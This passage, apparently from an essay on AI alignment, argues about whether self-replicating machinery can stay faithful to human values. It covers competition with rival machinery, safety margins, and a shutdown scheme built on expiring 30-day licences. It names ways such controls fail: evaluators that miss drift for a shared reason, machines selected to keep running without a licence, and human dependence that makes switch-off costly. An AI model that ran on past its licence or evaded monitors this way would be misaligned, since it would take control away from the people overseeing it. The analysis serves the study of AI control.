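Space on Earth is limited too. One tonne of machinery would equal the planet's mass after about 72 doublings, and people would be dead long before then. The table starts with equal amounts of faithful and rival machinery and shows the faithful share after the rivals have doubled 72 times.

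| Reduction in the faithful machinery's growth rate | Faithful share |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.7% |

Faithful machinery can therefore survive a 1 per cent handicap while there is still room to grow. Once that room runs out, faithful and rival machinery could still displace each other as parts wear out. If parts are replaced weekly, a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent per round would halve the ratio of faithful to rival machinery about every 13 years, while a disadvantage of one trillionth would take about 13 billion years to halve it.

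Shulman's figure of a trillionth is for carrying a directive that the probes can obey later. The plant has to keep the groundwater clean from the start, because people are already drinking it. Paying for trays and sensors, waiting for approvals and giving up some useful solvents probably reduce its growth by far more than a trillionth. Machinery that had spread through the solar system could spare the Earth with a smaller loss of growth, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. One participant in the discussion with Christiano agreed that the long-run loss was tiny, but expected systems that ignored human values to get ahead early on. In that early period, the machinery still depends on the Earth and fidelity slows its growth the most.

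A dominant institution could avoid this competition by stopping others from building rivals, as *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Its core could then be slow and expensive. But an institution that nobody can challenge could also preserve bad values for a very long time, which the paper treats as an existential risk.

Another possibility is to give the machines their own interest in protecting people. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* suggested universal rights for all individuals. An AI that doesn't know how powerful it will be later has a reason to support rules that protect the weak, and those rules could cover humans. Ellen replied that the machines would first learn to meet their own needs, which are lethal to us, so we would be dead before they extended any care to us. Ellen also said that Landry had spent years trying to build in this general kind of ethics and had concluded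 that it couldn't be implemented.

The commenter admitted that the idea works only if long-lived individuals hold much of the power among the machines. Such individuals are unlikely in Ellen's picture, where the parts constantly change. The powerful can also protect one another without protecting everyone weaker than themselves. People, for example, give one another rights but keep chickens in cages.

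### Wide margins and missing bolts

The core could also keep the machinery well within its known limits, leaving room for mistakes. A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* made this point as part of an argument that small errors need not compound.

Margins can be very effective. Suppose a river can safely carry 100 units of solvent a day, and a plant's daily discharge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average is 50, the plant will exceed the limit about once in 9,500 years, compared with about eight days a year if the average is 80. But if a retrained scheduler doubles the standard deviation, the plant will exceed the limit about twice a year even with an average of 50. The core would therefore have to monitor the variation as well as the average, and could reject changes that increased it.

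A margin can also disappear without affecting any measurement, as it did on the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight because of missing bolts. Factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded this. A record would have triggered an inspection after they closed the panel. The plant's gate has the same weakness, because it examines only the changes that reach it. The commenter who brought up Boeing noted that the company had already tightened its controls after two earlier Max crashes, and thought that more layers of control don't help if they all omit the same thing.

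Ellen replied to the reader's general point by saying that small errors stay small only if nothing selects for them, or if correction is thorough and fast enough to keep up. Nothing in Boeing's factory selected for missing bolts, but in a system that copied the factories that built aircraft fastest, skipping the record could have become standard practice.

Everyone on the flight survived, partly because the seats next to the panel were empty. Regulators grounded similar aircraft, and airlines found loose bolts on some of them. Aviation became safe through this process, which relies on failures small enough to learn from.

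### Foreseeing the problem and stopping

One of Ellen's critics argued that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would see where its own development was leading and do whatever it took to prevent that outcome, including shutting down itself and every other AI. Ellen replied that the critic was assuming an ability that had been shown, in the original argument, to be impossible for any AI.

Ellen's reply works against an AI that intends to steer the machinery safely forever, but much less well against one that intends to shut it down, because shutting a machine down takes far less control than running it safely for centuries. If Landry and Ellen's reasoning is sound, a superintelligence that understood it and cared about people would refuse to become self-sufficient. The danger would then come from systems that didn't care, didn't see the problem, or saw it too late.

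A system could stop too late if drift had already affected the part that decides when to stop. To guard against this, the fixed core could issue each machine a licence that expires after 30 days. A machine would shut down unless the gate renewed its licence, so if the core broke, the machines would stop rather than run unchecked. If dangerous drift took five years to develop, the evaluator would have about 60 chances to notice it. If each review had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching the drift, all 60 would miss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if the evaluator missed the drift for the same reason every month, 60 reviews would be no better than one.

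A shutdown also selects for machines that ignore it. If each of ten million machines has a one-in-a-billion chance of continuing to run without a licence, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. A single robot would soon wear out with the mines and chip plants shut down. The shutdown would fail if enough machines kept running to make their own replacements, which is much less likely unless they share a fault.

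The machinery would also become harder to switch off over time. If people came to depend on it for food and electricity, switching it off could kill many of them, so an evaluator that cared about people would have a good reason to renew the licences for another month.
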